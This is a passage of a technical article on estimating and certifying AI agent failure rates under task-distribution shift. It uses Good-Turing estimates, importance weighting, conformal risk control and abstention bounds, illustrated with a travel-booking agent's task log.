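If 30 of the 200 tasks in the log are each the only one of their kind, about 15% (30/200) of the next tasks will be of kinds that aren't in the log. This is leave-one-out testing applied to kinds. If we remove each task in turn, exactly those 30 have no match among the other 199.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case average squared error of this estimate is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. For 200 tasks, the typical error in that worst case is about 5.5 percentage points. The relative error can be much larger when new kinds are rare. If their true share is 0.1%, the estimate from 200 tasks will be either 0% or at least 0.5%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can be accurate in relative terms without some assumption about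 the distribution.

The result also depends on how the engineer defines a kind. If the only kinds are bookings and refunds, neither occurs just once and the estimate is 0%. If every different wording counts as a new kind, all 200 tasks are unique and the estimate is 100%. For the six cases on the line, using competence groups as kinds gives 2/6, or 33%, the same as the share of leave-one-out tests that fail. A useful definition groups tasks so that success on one is good evidence of success on another. Even then, the 15% is not a failure rate, because the agent may solve some new kinds of task and fail on familiar ones.

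### When the mix of tasks changes

Each method makes assumptions about how the logged tasks relate to future ones:

| Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Binomial bound | Tasks are independent and come from the same source as future tasks; the cutoff doesn't depend on the test outcomes |
| Fixed-sequence testing | As above, except that the order of the cutoffs is what has to be independent of the outcomes |
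| Conformal risk control | Logged and future tasks are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely; the loss never falls as the cutoff loosens |
| Good-Turing estimate | Tasks are independent and come from the same source; the definition of a kind is fixed beforehand |
| Importance weighting | The change in frequencies is known; each kind of task is as hard as before; the log includes every kind that arises in deployment |

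Importance weighting adjusts for a change in how often different tasks arise. Each logged task gets the weight

w = share of such tasks in deployment / share of such tasks in the log.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced these weights into conformal prediction, and Angelopoulos and colleagues extended them to other losses.

Suppose the company's 200 tasks were 160 bookings, with 8 failures, and 40 refunds, with 16 failures. If bookings and refunds become equally common, each logged booking gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each refund a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. For an agent that accepts everything, the weighted failure rate is 22.5% instead of 12%. The weighted estimate is less precise because it depends heavily on only 40 refunds. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of tasks is (Σw)² / Σw², which gives 128 here instead of 200.

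A large weight can make the guarantee much weaker. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 in one region and close to 1 elsewhere. Any bound that scales with the largest weight then effectively divides the number of tasks by about 21, so 200 tasks would count as fewer than ten.

Weighting cannot correct for a region with no logged tasks, because it has no outcomes to weight. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the formal requirement that anything that can occur in deployment must also have been able to occur in the calibration data. Suppose a tenth of the company's new tasks are visa applications, which the log doesn't contain, and the rest are half bookings and half refunds. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 20%, if the agent handles every visa application correctly, to about 30%,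 if it fails on all of them. The company can test some visa applications or have the agent decline them, but no calculation on the existing log can narrow that range.

Engineers may also be tempted to cap extreme weights. Feng and colleagues propose weighting phone actions by how often each app is in use and limiting the weights to a fixed range. If an app's share rises from 2% to 10%, its proper weight is 5. A cap of 3 would make the estimate more stable but would underweight that app's failures. Weighting can't correct for a change in the tools, because a task that used to succeed may now fail.

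### Tests of the guarantees under shift

In practice the engineer usually has to estimate the weights. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measures how this affects a procedure that either certifies a maximum error rate together with a minimum acceptance rate, or refuses to certify anything. In 1,024 artificial settings, the procedure issued a certificate in 583 with the true weights but in only 8 with estimated weights. None of these certificates was wrong. A weighted conformal method without the joint guarantee clearly broke the limits in 40 settings, and a method that plugged in estimated weights did so in 662.

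Liu and colleagues then used questions about Wikipedia articles to try to certify a question-answering system for questions about news stories, but the procedure did not certify it. They also proved that if the engineer knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can certify both rates for every possible shift, however much data it has.

Sometimes the target is out of reach for a simpler reason. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that a system with failure rate μ must abstain on at least

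(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its inputs to keep the failure rate on the rest at α. The travel agent fails on 12% of tasks, so it must decline at least 7.4% of them to reach 5%, even if it could pick out its failures perfectly. After the shift to equal numbers of bookings and refunds, it must decline at least 18.4%. No reweighting or clever cutoff can get below this minimum.

Kotte also calibrated language models on one data set and used them on another without recalibrating. With a target of 10%, the error rate on accepted inputs was too high in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each result didn't help with any of the seven step sizes Kotte tried. When the monitor was given the correct answer for every input, including those it declined, the error rate wasn't too high in any of the 16 cases. Kotte proved that feedback on accepted inputs alone can't guarantee a target error rate under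 arbitrary shifts in the data. A company that relies on a monitor with full feedback therefore has to find out what its agent would have done on the tasks the monitor declined.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that chose between fixed options or abstained, in ten environments covering four kinds of shift. The target was a 10% error rate on answered questions. With a certified threshold on a learned uncertainty score, the error rate exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the model. It did so in 5 to 15 tests with a certified threshold on the model's highest option probability, and in 9 to 14 with conformal prediction sets. Each threshold was allowed a 10% chance of exceeding the target, so fewer than three violations in 27 would be expected if the guarantee had carried over to the new data. Saeed and colleagues say that no guarantee is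 possible for shifts the system hasn't seen.

They deliberately left nearest-neighbour distance out of the score. A risk model trained on two example shifts learns that answers to distant inputs are likely to be wrong, but in their tests some distant inputs were easy and some close ones got confident wrong answers. They used distance only to choose which certified threshold applied, and that made little difference. The same objection applies to the travel company's cutoff of 0.3. Its certificate is valid for tasks like the logged ones even if distance predicts failure poorly. But when the tasks change, the relationship between distance and failure may change too, as it did for the image classifiers whose thresholds failed in new domains.

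A system that keeps learning violates the assumption of exchangeable data by design. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested a rule for this situation on a medical language model that was updated continually while it answered exam questions. The rule has to keep the running error rate within budget at every moment, not just at the end. It did so in all 20 repetitions at each of three budgets. But the model's overall failure rate was 28.5%, and at budgets of 20% and 25%, no method that stayed within budget answered any questions. By Kotte's formula, a perfect ranking of the questions would allow the model to answer up to 95% of them at the 25% budget. The methods therefore probably refused because good answers were hard to tell from bad ones and because a limit that applies at every moment is strict.

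Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, applied the idea to individual memories. Their agent answers multi-step questions and stores shortcuts, which can go out of date when the facts change. At first the agent works out each answer in full and checks the shortcut alongside it. It certifies the shortcut for use only after enough checked results show that relying on it is worthwhile, and it restarts the test when it learns of a relevant change. When the agent was notified of changes and the test judged only the shortcuts' answers, the method made no false certifications in 5,779 periods in which one was possible. Without notices, agents that only count each memory's successes and failures gave 7 to 13.5 times as many outdated answers as this method did. These tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters and required an exact check of each answer.

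A statistical guarantee is hardest to obtain for rarely used memories. In Zhou and colleagues' model, telling a shortcut that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 75% of the time takes about 21 checked uses at a 5% risk of error. A shortcut with an average of 100 checked uses between changes in the facts can then be used for about 81% of its questions. One with an average of 10 can be used for only about 12%, because the facts usually change before the agent has completed those checks.
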